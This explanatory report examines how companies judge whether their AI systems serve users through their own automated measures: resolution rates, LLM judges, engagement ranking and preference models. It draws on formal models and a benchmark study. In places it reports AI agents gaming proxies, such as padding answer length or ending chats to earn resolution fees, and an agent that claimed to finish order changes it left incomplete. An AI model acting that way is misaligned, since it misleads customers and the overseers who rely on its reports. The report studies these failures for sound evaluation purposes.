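# When deployers use their own automated measures to judge whether their AI serves people

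## What the measures count and what they are taken to show

Companies that run AI systems for the public usually judge those systems by numbers from their own records. A retailer counts the support chats that its chatbot finished without a human. A social media company counts clicks and minutes of use, and a chatbot company counts thumbs-up ratings. Some companies have a second AI model score each conversation for satisfaction. Companies use the results in advertising and in deciding which version of a product to release. In customer service, the results sometimes also affect the bill.

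A *deployer* is an organisation that runs an AI system for users, whether or not it built the model. *User welfare* means how well off the system leaves those users. Nobody can observe welfare directly across millions of conversations, so deployers measure a *proxy*, a more easily observed quantity that stands in for it. The dispute is over how often the proxy fails to match welfare, and who could tell when it does.

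### One conversation, five scores

Suppose a hotel guest sees that her card was charged twice for one stay and opens the hotel chain's support chat. The AI agent (a chatbot that answers customers and can sometimes act on their accounts) replies that pending charges usually disappear within five working days. She writes back that both charges have already cleared. The agent sends the same explanation with a link to a help article. She closes the window and asks her bank to reverse the payment.

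| Measure | Formula | Score for this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | conversations that end without reaching a human agent ÷ all conversations | Success |
| Resolution rate | conversations that meet the vendor's rule for "solved" ÷ all conversations | Depends on the vendor |
| Survey CSAT (customer satisfaction score) | answers of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale ÷ all answers | None, unless she fills in the survey |
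| LLM judge (a large language model that scores transcripts) | conversations the model scores 4 or 5 ÷ all conversations it scores | Depends on how the model treats the repeated answer |
| Return-visit count | cases with no repeat contact within a set period ÷ all cases | Success, because she went to her bank |

Containment dates from automated phone menus, which were meant to keep simple calls away from human agents, as Angselius Schönbeck recounts in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* It is a sensible measure for that purpose, since a call that never reaches a person costs less. But it is weak evidence of service, because a containment rate of 70 percent does not separate callers who got what they needed from callers who hung up. The guest's quiet exit is a case of *silent abandonment*, where a customer leaves without closing the conversation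 and the system may record her as served.

Resolution rates are supposed to fix this, and vendors go about it in different ways. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, records a "confirmed" resolution when the customer writes something like "that helped", and an "assumed" resolution when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. So if the guest leaves without replying, Fin counts a success and the hotel chain owes Intercom $0.99. For companies that use Fin with another firm's help desk, Fin's pricing rules set the wait before an assumed resolution at 24 hours. Fin records no resolution if its own last message was a question, or if it detects frustration and hands the customer to a human, and Intercom reverses the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. None of these exceptions covers a guest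 who stays polite and phones her bank. If the deployer has turned on a setting that collects details before a handover, Fin even counts a customer who asks for a person and then goes quiet as resolved.

Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours and also uses an AI evaluation to check that the bot's reply was relevant. In 2026 it loosened the definition of its headline rate. Until 18 May, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate counted only "verified" resolutions, those with further signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It now also counts "contained" resolutions, which involved no human agent. Suppose that of 100 conversations, 40 are verified, 20 are contained, 20 are escalated and 20 involve no real automation. The old formula gives 40 percent and the new one gives 60, even though customers received the same replies. Zendesk also applied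 the new definition to up to two years of past conversations. However, it displays the two kinds of resolution separately and bills only for verified ones.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, could count the guest's session as either resolved or abandoned. A session counts as resolved if the user confirms it, or if the user does not respond and "the agent's logic determined success". It counts as abandoned if it sits idle for 60 minutes without resolution or escalation. The result therefore depends largely on how the hotel chain's staff wrote the logic. Rasa, another maker of such tools, also lets deployers decide what counts as a successful conversation.

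The vendor Ada has the strictest-sounding formula, which Lazzaro (2026) sets out in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article on Ada's own site. A conversation counts as resolved only if it is relevant, accurate, safe and free of human involvement. Software tests accuracy by estimating whether the company's support documents logically entail the answer. The hotel's reply about pending charges was wrong in her case, but it would probably pass this test because it matches the help article. The conversation would then count as resolved unless it failed the relevance check.

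An LLM judge uses more information. Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* describes Intercom's version, which combines signals such as answer quality, customer effort and strong emotion into one rating from 1 to 5. Since the agent's second answer only repeated the first, the model might mark answer quality as negative and the conversation as poor. It might equally find no strong emotion and an answer that matched the documentation. A deployer that disagrees with a score can tag the conversation and filter it out of its reports.

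Return visits are the only measure in the table taken after the chat ends. Microsoft's version, first-contact resolution, counts cases with no return within seven days, and Angselius Schönbeck recommends checking for repeat calls within 48 or 72 hours. Outside customer service, a return is treated as a success rather than a failure. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that its chatbot is useful enough to return to. That count also includes users who come back because the previous day's answer failed.

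### Engagement, thumbs data and preference models

Feeds have no ticket to close, so their operators count use. *Engagement* covers clicks, watch time, replies, reposts and return visits. On a platform such as X (formerly Twitter) it also decides what people see. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and the ranking system adds up the results:

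score of a post = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

PPC Land lists fifteen actions covered by the code that X released in January 2026, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. The code gives negative weights to actions that signal rejection. A Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of Twitter's 2023 release was positive about the high weight on negative feedback, which lets users improve their own feeds. In August 2026, X also published the current weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

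In a hypothetical feed that weights a reply at 10 and a like at 1, a post with a 5 percent chance of a reply and a 10 percent chance of a like scores 0.6. A post with a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 30 percent chance of a like scores 0.4 and ranks lower, although it is three times as likely to get a like. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. Because the owner optimizes the feed for the same number it uses to judge success, that number can rise while becoming a less reliable sign of people's welfare.

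Chatbot deployers collect *thumbs data*, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users choose to give individual replies. They usually summarize it as the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, which leaves out everyone who clicked neither.

Ratings have more influence when developers use them in training. Developers typically start with a model that has learned to predict text, then adjust it using human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the *preference model*, on many such choices to give every response a score s. In the common form, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to shift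 the chatbot toward high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Thumbs data can supply part of the signal. The reward predicts which response a person would choose on reading it, before seeing how the advice turns out.

### Three standards of user welfare

Whether a system served someone depends on the standard used. Suppose a hotel guest asks a chatbot to remove a duplicate charge from her card. The chatbot meets the *completed task* standard if the charge is removed, the *considered judgement* standard if she would endorse the exchange on reflection, and the *later wellbeing* standard if she is better off weeks afterward. All three standards lead to the same conclusion in this case, and the completed task is the easiest to check because the refund leaves a record.

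Task completion, user endorsement and later wellbeing can diverge when people ask an AI for personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. The task was completed, since people wanted advice and got it. Acting on the advice suggests that many also endorsed it, though following advice is not quite the same as approving of it later. As Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes, the researchers asked about wellbeing right after the chat and again two weeks later. They found no significant lasting gain over casual conversation.

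A good mood at the end of a chat does not by itself meet any of the three standards. In the month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users raised their mood during conversations about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided a relationship. The effect shrank with repetition, and users' psychosocial health did not improve.

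No single standard suits every system. Judging a refund bot by its customers' happiness a month later would be silly, and judging a companion chatbot by completed tasks would miss most of what could go wrong. Using later wellbeing as the standard is also somewhat paternalistic, since a person may reasonably want something that does not make them happier. A deployer that claims to serve its users should at least say which standard it has in mind.

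### Automated is one thing, self-owned another

The complaint that a machine produced a score is easy to confuse with the complaint that the company evaluated its own work. A measure is *automated* if someone computes it from logs or with a model, without asking the user or checking the result by hand. It is *self-owned* if the deployer controls its definition, data, calculation and publication. A measure can have either property without the other.

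When Intercom uses the CX Score on its own support desk, the measure is both automated and the company's own. A satisfaction survey that a company sends to its customers is also its own measure, but the customers supply the answers. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score how well other companies' chatbots would satisfy particular users. That measure is automated but comes from outside the companies being judged, except for Meituan, the Chinese company where two of the researchers work. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a survey in which university researchers asked 715 X users about their values, then compared the answers with their feeds.

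| | Self-owned | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated** | Intercom's CX Score on Intercom's own support chats | Wang and colleagues' model-scored benchmark |
| **Asks users** | A company's satisfaction survey of its own customers | The Stanford-led survey of X users |

Thumbs data go in the bottom row because they come from users, but a preference model trained on them goes in the top row because it scores replies that no user has rated.

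Customer service is harder to place in the columns because the hotel chain is the deployer, but the vendor defined what counts as a resolution and runs the calculation. The measure is still not independent, since the vendor earns money on each success. Intercom warns buyers in Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own work, often with billing tied to the grade. It recommends "independent quality scoring" and gives its own CX Score as an example.

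### Why deployers use them, and what would make them valid

There are good, mostly practical reasons to use automated measures. Asking people is slow and expensive, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to repeat for every new model. Few people answer surveys. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that among Intercom's customers that use surveys, 39 percent of conversations triggered one and 21 percent of those got a reply, so only about 8 percent of conversations received a score. Cisco, which sells software that predicts satisfaction from recorded calls, adds that the people who do answer tend to have had very good or very bad experiences. A judge model can score nearly every chat while there is still time to call the customer back. A support director at Intercom said the Customer Experience (CX) Score put customer satisfaction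 with the team at 70 to 80 percent and identified complaints that staff would never have found by hand.

Coverage and speed do not establish a measure's *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale may give the same reading every morning and still be a bad measure of fitness. A valid satisfaction score should agree with other good evidence of satisfaction, fall when service gets worse, and stay the same when only the counting rule changes. Zendesk's revised rate does not meet the last condition.

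Generic LLM judges agreed poorly with users in Wang and colleagues' data, which hold 6,474 chatbot replies rated by 90 users in China. The judges' scores correlated with the users' ratings at 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At 0.21, a judge's scores account for only about 4 percent of the variation in users' ratings. A version that was first given each user's past ratings reached 0.36. These were planning tasks such as trips and recipes, where taste matters a good deal, so a judge may do better on refunds.

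Intercom's own check looks much stronger, but it compares the model with support agents who worked from the same conversations. Experienced Intercom agents scored 2,000 conversations, and the CX Score matched them with an F-score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.8. This agreement is useful evidence that the model can replace a support agent reviewing transcripts, but it doesn't show how the customer fared.

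The difference matters most where the CX Score and customer surveys disagree. Across 53 companies, the CX Score was 10 percent lower than the surveys for chats that humans handled. Intercom's explanation is fair. Chats with a survey answer scored 13 percent higher than chats without one, so satisfied customers were probably more likely to reply. For chats that the AI agent handled, the CX Score was higher than the surveys. Intercom found no such response bias there and concluded that people judge bots more harshly, citing outside research in which customers rated chatbots lower than human agents. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if customers knew the answer had not worked and the CX Score reflected only how well it read. Deciding between the two explanations requires facts that are not in the transcript, such as whether the second charge was ever taken off the card.

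## Formal models of how a measure can rise while users lose

A formal model can show what would have to be true for a score to rise while users do worse, so an outsider knows what to check. It cannot show how often deployers misjudge their users, or whether a particular hotel guest got her money back. Scores can mislead because some users never answer, because optimizing a proxy makes it diverge from the goal, because people choose things they later regret, or because the company that owns the numbers decides which to publish.

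### Missing answers

Let S be 1 for each customer the system helped and 0 for everyone else. A satisfaction survey yields the average of S among the people who answered. By the definition of a conditional average, that equals the average of S × answered, divided by the share who answered. Rewriting the top of the fraction with a covariance (a measure of how far two things go together) gives:

E[S | answered] = E[S] + Cov(S, answered) ÷ P(answered)

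The survey is accurate on average only if helped and unhelped customers are equally likely to answer.

In an invented example, a company's AI agent handles 1,000 customers and helps 600. The survey is answered by 120 of the customers it helped (20 percent) and 20 of the 400 it didn't (5 percent). The score is therefore 120 ÷ 140, or 86 percent, although the agent helped only 60 percent of all customers. In the formula, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.036, and dividing by the response rate of 0.14 gives the error of 26 points. Surveying 100,000 customers at the same response rates would still produce 86 percent, but with a smaller margin of error that would make the wrong score look more reliable.

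The score can also rise as service gets worse. Suppose that a year later the agent helps only 500 of 1,000 customers, and the share of unhelped customers who answer the survey has fallen from 5 percent to 2 percent. Now 100 helped and 10 unhelped customers reply, and the score rises to 91 percent.

The score can also be too low. If 5 percent of the helped customers and 20 percent of the rest had answered in the first year, it would have been 27 percent. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the score is too high or too low. With 120 good answers, 20 bad ones and 860 silent customers, the true share could be anywhere from 12 to 98 percent. A vendor that counts silence as an assumed resolution in effect reports the top of that range. A company can check its operating records to find how many silent customers it failed. The usual remedy is to phone a random sample of the silent group.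 In the first-year example, 480 of the 860 silent customers, or 56 percent, got help. Adding them to the 120 who gave good answers makes 600 of 1,000 customers, which brings the estimate back to 60 percent.

### Optimizing a proxy

A measure with no missing answers can still go wrong once a company acts on it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures it covers into four variants. The examples in the table are invented.

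| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking a high score also picks good luck in the measuring | The chatbot version with the best test score was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Optimization leaves the range in which anyone observed the link | Shorter chats went with happier customers, until the company cut chats to one reply |
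| Causal | The company changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Customers used to close the window once they had their answer, so the company makes the window close itself |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the measure | A vendor that earns a fee per resolution tunes its agent to end conversations |

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable but fairly mild. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, and the rest of its lead is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to correct for, because a company that knows how noisy its measure is can discount the score accordingly. The top-scoring version is still the most likely to be the best.

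Optimizing a measure does more harm when its errors are occasionally huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If an LLM judge scores most replies roughly correctly but wildly overrates one in a thousand, the best-scoring of five replies will usually be good, but the best-scoring of 100,000 will almost certainly be one the judge overrated.

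A preference model can produce the causal variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model trained on human choices may learn to reward length. A developer that optimizes against that model then gets longer answers that are no more informative.

Users can also change what a measure means. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also models campaigns to boost posts that users believe the ranking suppresses. Under certain conditions, such a campaign improves recommendations for a neglected minority and benefits users as a group, even though clicks no longer reliably show what the clicker likes.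 A platform that profits from engagement also gains, because the extra clicks earn it money whether or not they reflect anyone's taste.

Incentive pay makes these problems worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The employer offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results, and the employee seeks the most pay for the least trouble. In the main version, the trouble depends only on total effort, so a larger bonus for one task leads the employee to put less effort into the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a flat wage, even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the case for a bonus on one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. Their main example is paying teachers by test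 scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In an invented customer-support version of the model, a team can spend its hours closing chats or repairing the billing faults that cause them. Customers' benefit is √(hours on closing) + √(hours on repairs), where the square roots represent diminishing returns. On a flat salary, the team works 80 hours and splits them evenly, for a benefit of 6.3 + 6.3 = 12.6. With a bonus for closed chats, it works 100 hours, all on closing, for a benefit of 10 + 0 = 10. The part that management measures rises from 6.3 to 10, while customers' total benefit falls from 12.6 to 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the job, with strong incentives for whoever does the easily measured work and weak ones for whoever does the rest. A deployer could likewise assign billing repairs to someone other than the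 team or vendor it pays per resolution.

### Leaving out what users value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models software that simply maximizes the objective its designers wrote down. People care about L attributes of the world, the objective includes only J of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Its example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are hard to measure.

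The positions below are invented, with a floor of zero for every attribute, but they fit the paper's constraint.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. So if a company checks its proxy against user welfare early on and correctly finds that the two move together, they may still diverge later.

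Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any diversity is left, the software can trade some of it for more revenue. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, a world pushed far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor of zero prevents this. The result also assumes that the optimization runs to its end, while a real product team may stop or change course much earlier.

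The paper offers two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while optimizing the rest. The other is to keep rewriting the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, faster than the software changes the world. Both are sensible, but they require someone to track things the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

A recommender that leaves out something users care about can harm many of them without making the average user worse off. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated residents of an artificial city who received suggestions for cafés, museums and gyms. The standard recommender ranked places mostly by popularity, ratings and match, and gave little weight to the travel required. It left 39.7 percent of residents worse off than their own choice would have and 43.8 percent better off,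 but average utility was still higher than with no recommender. When suggestions had to pass a welfare test that included travel, the share of people harmed fell to about 31 percent. Even a recommender with better knowledge of everyone's preferences harmed 27.8 percent, partly because it did not account for traffic. The residents were synthetic and their tastes assumed, so these percentages are not estimates of harm from real map apps.

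### When people choose what they do not want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. It finds that even this platform can go wrong.

Each user in the model has a reflective self, whose view counts as the user's welfare, and an impulsive self. Four quantities matter:

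- The *value* v is the reflective self's average benefit from an item, such as a video.
- The *outside option* W is what the user would gain by spending that time elsewhere.
- The *span* q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- The *moreishness* p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without asking whether it is worth it.

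A session starts with a stretch the user wants. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then comes a stretch in which the reflective self is done but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W in lost time. Adding the two stretches gives:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

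If utility would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. Moreishness lowers utility and lengthens the session, while span increases both as long as v exceeds W. The next table uses the invented values v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
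| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

The platform cannot tell from session length whether an average session of five items gives the user a utility of 1 or 10. If it keeps whichever version holds people longest, and its versions differ only in moreishness (p), it ends up at p = 0.8, where the user gets no net benefit from the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that users always end up with no net benefit when only moreishness varies. If the platform then raises p another step, the user quits entirely, right after a long run of rising session lengths.

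Moreishness isn't always bad, since moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If value in the example rose with moreishness as v = 3 + 2p, utility would climb from 4 to 5 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero at about p = 0.88. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that would have done the job. Similarly, a chatbot gets more engagement by taking twelve messages to fix a problem it could have fixed in two.

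Engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The paper bounds how much users can lose under those conditions. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that value always lies within 0.1 of 3, and that the best feed gives users a utility of about 4 from sessions of two items. Choosing the most engaging feed then lowers their utility by at most about 0.56. The model leaves out habit formation and assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. Field experiments would have to determine whether a real feed is closer to salad or to potato chips, which is the paper's own comparison.

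*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item people pick rather than how long they stay. Each item has some *enrichment*, its real value to the user, and some *temptation*, its immediate pull. People choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Their later ratings are also weighted averages, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in them because rating takes some reflection.

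Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a prank clip scores 1 and 6. A user who gives enrichment 25 percent of the weight and temptation 75 percent when choosing scores the documentary at 3.5 and the clip at 4.75, so she watches the clip. If she reverses these weights when rating, she rates the documentary at 6.5 and the clip at 2.25. Her clicks and ratings therefore rank the two items in opposite orders. Adding the clip to a menu that had only the documentary cuts her enrichment from 8 to 1. In standard models an extra option doesn't harm the user this way because she can ignore it, but in this model one tempting item can make her worse off by any amount.

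In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives outside the platform were more tempting and less enriching, so platforms should not always rank by ratings alone. In their example, a user who would otherwise be gambling online gets nothing from a worthy video that she skips, but a cat video at least keeps her from betting. The researchers' own method, which accounts for the alternatives, beat both, though they tested it on simulated choices, even where the ratings came from real film viewers. They also say that the model fits YouTube or Netflix better than X, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

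### Choosing which numbers to publish

The models so far assume that the deployer believes its own measure, but a company with several measures can also choose among them after seeing the results. Suppose it has k measures of the same true quantity, each with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, and publishes the highest result. On average, that result will overstate the truth by the expected maximum of the k errors, which is about 0.6 standard deviations for two measures, 1.2 for five and 1.5 for ten.

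In an invented example, the true satisfaction rate is 60 percent and each measure has a standard error of 4 points. If the company publishes the highest of five measures, the figure will average about 65 percent, and the highest of ten will average about 66. If true satisfaction then falls to 58 while the company switches from a single fixed measure to the highest of ten, the published figure rises from about 60 to 64, without anyone falsifying a result. The effect is smaller when measures are built on the same logs, because they share some of their errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the highest of five overstates satisfaction by about 0.8 standard errors instead of 1.2. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many measures the company had looked at, but companies seldom disclose that.

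According to a well-known argument, the market should solve this problem. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently set out the argument in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the steps. Suppose four vendors have verifiable resolution rates of 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent (again invented). If none of them publishes its rate, buyers assume each has the average, 67.5. The best vendor therefore gains by publishing its 90. Buyers now assume an average of 60 for the three silent vendors, so the one with 80 publishes too. That leaves an average of 50, so the vendor with 60 publishes. Buyers can then work out that the last vendor is the worst, and so they know all four rates.

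The argument is elegant, but several of its assumptions look doubtful for deployers:

- **Buyers know that the company has the information.** Many companies have never checked whether their customers' problems went away. Suppose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all companies have never measured theirs. A silent company may then have bad numbers or none. The unraveling stops at about 41: companies that know their rate is higher publish it, companies that know it is lower keep quiet, and buyers rate every silent company at 41.
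- **Disclosure is free and buyers can verify it.** Checking outcomes costs money, and a log-based rate is hard to verify without the logs. A truthful figure under a generous definition also differs from a verified outcome.
- **Buyers are suspicious of what is missing.** Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary customer wonders why he chose that chart. A buyer who has never heard of repeat-contact rates won't notice that a vendor left them out.
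- **Everyone agrees on what counts as good news.** The blog post's title adds that silence may be safest when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A containment rate of 90 percent could please a finance director and alarm the customers.

In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms that use what they know about people to decide what to tell them. They find that this selective disclosure can benefit both the firms and their audience, depending on how much the firms compete and how wary the audience is.

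### Whether competition protects users

The main objection to all these models is that users can leave. A company that serves people badly loses them, so its profit should rise and fall with their welfare, and it has a strong reason to find out when its measures are wrong. This objection has considerable merit, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps show how much.

With no rival, the threat of leaving guarantees users very little. They stay as long as utility is above zero, so the platform in the table could raise p to 0.8. If a rival offers sessions worth 3 to the same user, the platform has to offer at least 3 to keep her, so it cannot raise p above 0.5. A rival worth 3.9 would force p below 0.1. Strong competition therefore protects users in this model, but only if some rival is better, because users gain nothing by switching if every feed sets p at 0.8.

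A platform that wants to serve its users well can also learn from who leaves. Suppose it has 100 users with an outside option of 1 and 100 with an outside option of 2, and otherwise the same invented values as before. With p = 0, everyone comes and views two items, 400 in all. At p = 0.75, the 100 users with the higher outside option have left, and the others view five items each, 500 in all. Average session length has more than doubled and total viewing is up by a quarter, but the remaining users get a utility of 1 instead of 4. Of these measures, only the number of users, which has halved, indicates the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching that number alongside session length, and asking people how long they had wanted to stay. The users who remained at p = 0.75 wanted two items and viewed five. Such surveys are useful, but some people don't answer, and those who have quit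 are the hardest to reach.

Retention can keep a deployer honest only if users can tell whether the system served them. A guest can see a duplicate charge on her statement, but someone who took career advice from a chatbot may never learn what other advice would have led to. Most people in the British advice trial followed GPT-4o's advice without a significant lasting gain, and people could easily keep using such a service.

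Users must also be able to leave easily, and their leaving must cost the company more than bad service saves it. These conditions often fail in customer support. The guest chose the hotel for its location and price, and she cannot take her billing dispute to another hotel's chatbot. If she books elsewhere next summer, the vendor has already collected its fee for the resolution, and the hotel chain may never connect the lost booking to the chat. A subscription chatbot with close rivals is different, since an unhappy user can cancel this month and the company sees it. Even there, the company has to follow users for long enough. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement is highest just before people quit, so a company relying on a two-week test that ends before then would choose the version that drives them away.

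## Tests of automated satisfaction scores against verified outcomes

Measuring how often a satisfaction score is wrong requires knowing what actually happened to each customer. This is hard to establish for live support chats but easy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), because whoever wrote each task also recorded the correct result. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used two benchmarks to check a routine that developers often use to choose between versions of a support agent. A language model (LLM) plays the customer and chats with each version, an LLM judge scores the transcripts, and the developer releases the version with the higher average. The routine costs a few cents per transcript. The three researchers, who work at Amazon, say teams almost never check whether it ranks versions in the same order as a test of real outcomes would.

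### How GAUGE works

The main benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates the support desks of an online shop and an airline. Each simulated customer has a written goal, such as changing an order, and the agent has tools for reading and editing the company's database. After the chat, a program checks whether the database is in the state the task requires. In the shop tasks, but not the airline tasks, a language model also checks some of the agent's statements. This check changed the result in only 4.5 percent of the chats where it applied.

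Bodhwani and colleagues ran models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI, most of them at two randomness settings. This gave 25 agent configurations and about 3,700 transcripts. Three kinds of rater scored chats from 1 to 7, and a score of 5 or more counted as satisfied.

| Rater | What the rater sees | What the rater scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-aware judge (an LLM) | The whole record, including the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database | Whether the agent followed policy and resolved the task, then efficiency and manners |
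| Feeling-only judge (an LLM) | Only the messages | How the chat would have felt to an ordinary shopper |
| Human panel (three people) | Only the messages, for 150 chats | How the chat would have felt |

The panel members did not know which agent they were rating, how the language models had scored it, or whether the task had succeeded.

### Satisfied customers, failed tasks

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with people's, and the judges did very well on that test. Scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correlated with the panel's at 0.85, and scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.83. The panel members' agreement with each other limited the possible correlation to about 0.85, so the judges had almost no room to improve on this measure.

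But the panel's ratings had no useful relation to whether the agent had done the job. The counts for all 150 chats follow from the published figures:

| | Task failed | Task done | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied (40 chats) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Panel not satisfied (110 chats) | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All chats (150) | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The failure rate is 57.5 percent in every row, so in this sample a satisfied rating does not change the odds of failure. The rate among satisfied chats would prove little by itself, since hard tasks produce many failures whatever the raters think. If satisfaction were a weak signal, satisfied chats might fail 50 percent of the time, and a company could still learn something by collecting many ratings. A million ratings like the ones in this sample would measure very precisely how pleasant the chats were, but they would give no information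 about how many customers got what they came for.

With 23 failures among only 40 satisfied chats, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 71 percent. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 chats is better evidence. It was −0.15, which makes more than a slight positive relation unlikely. The panel also rated respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these correlated with success by more than 0.17 in either direction. These four ratings and satisfaction mostly rose and fell together, so they amount to one measure of a pleasant chat rather than five separate tests.

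One of the shop tasks shows how a failure can go unnoticed. A customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple v-neck. The agent verified his identity, listed the options and reported that it had completed both changes. He left satisfied, and the panel gave the chat 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one pending order unchanged. It had made 12 of 13 database operations correctly, so the benchmark's failures include near misses that a customer might consider partial successes.

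Bodhwani and colleagues also tested twelve versions of an agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and deliberately restricted four of them so that they could not work properly. One of the four had to stop mid-task after six steps and completed nothing. The panel still gave its chats an average of 4.6, higher than seven of the eight working versions. Each message in these unfinished chats read as helpful, and the raters could not see that nothing had changed in the database. The exact order is unreliable because only about a dozen chats were rated per version. The panel gave the other three restricted versions its lowest averages, between 2.7 and 3.1, which suggests that people notice some breakdowns but miss those where the messages read well.

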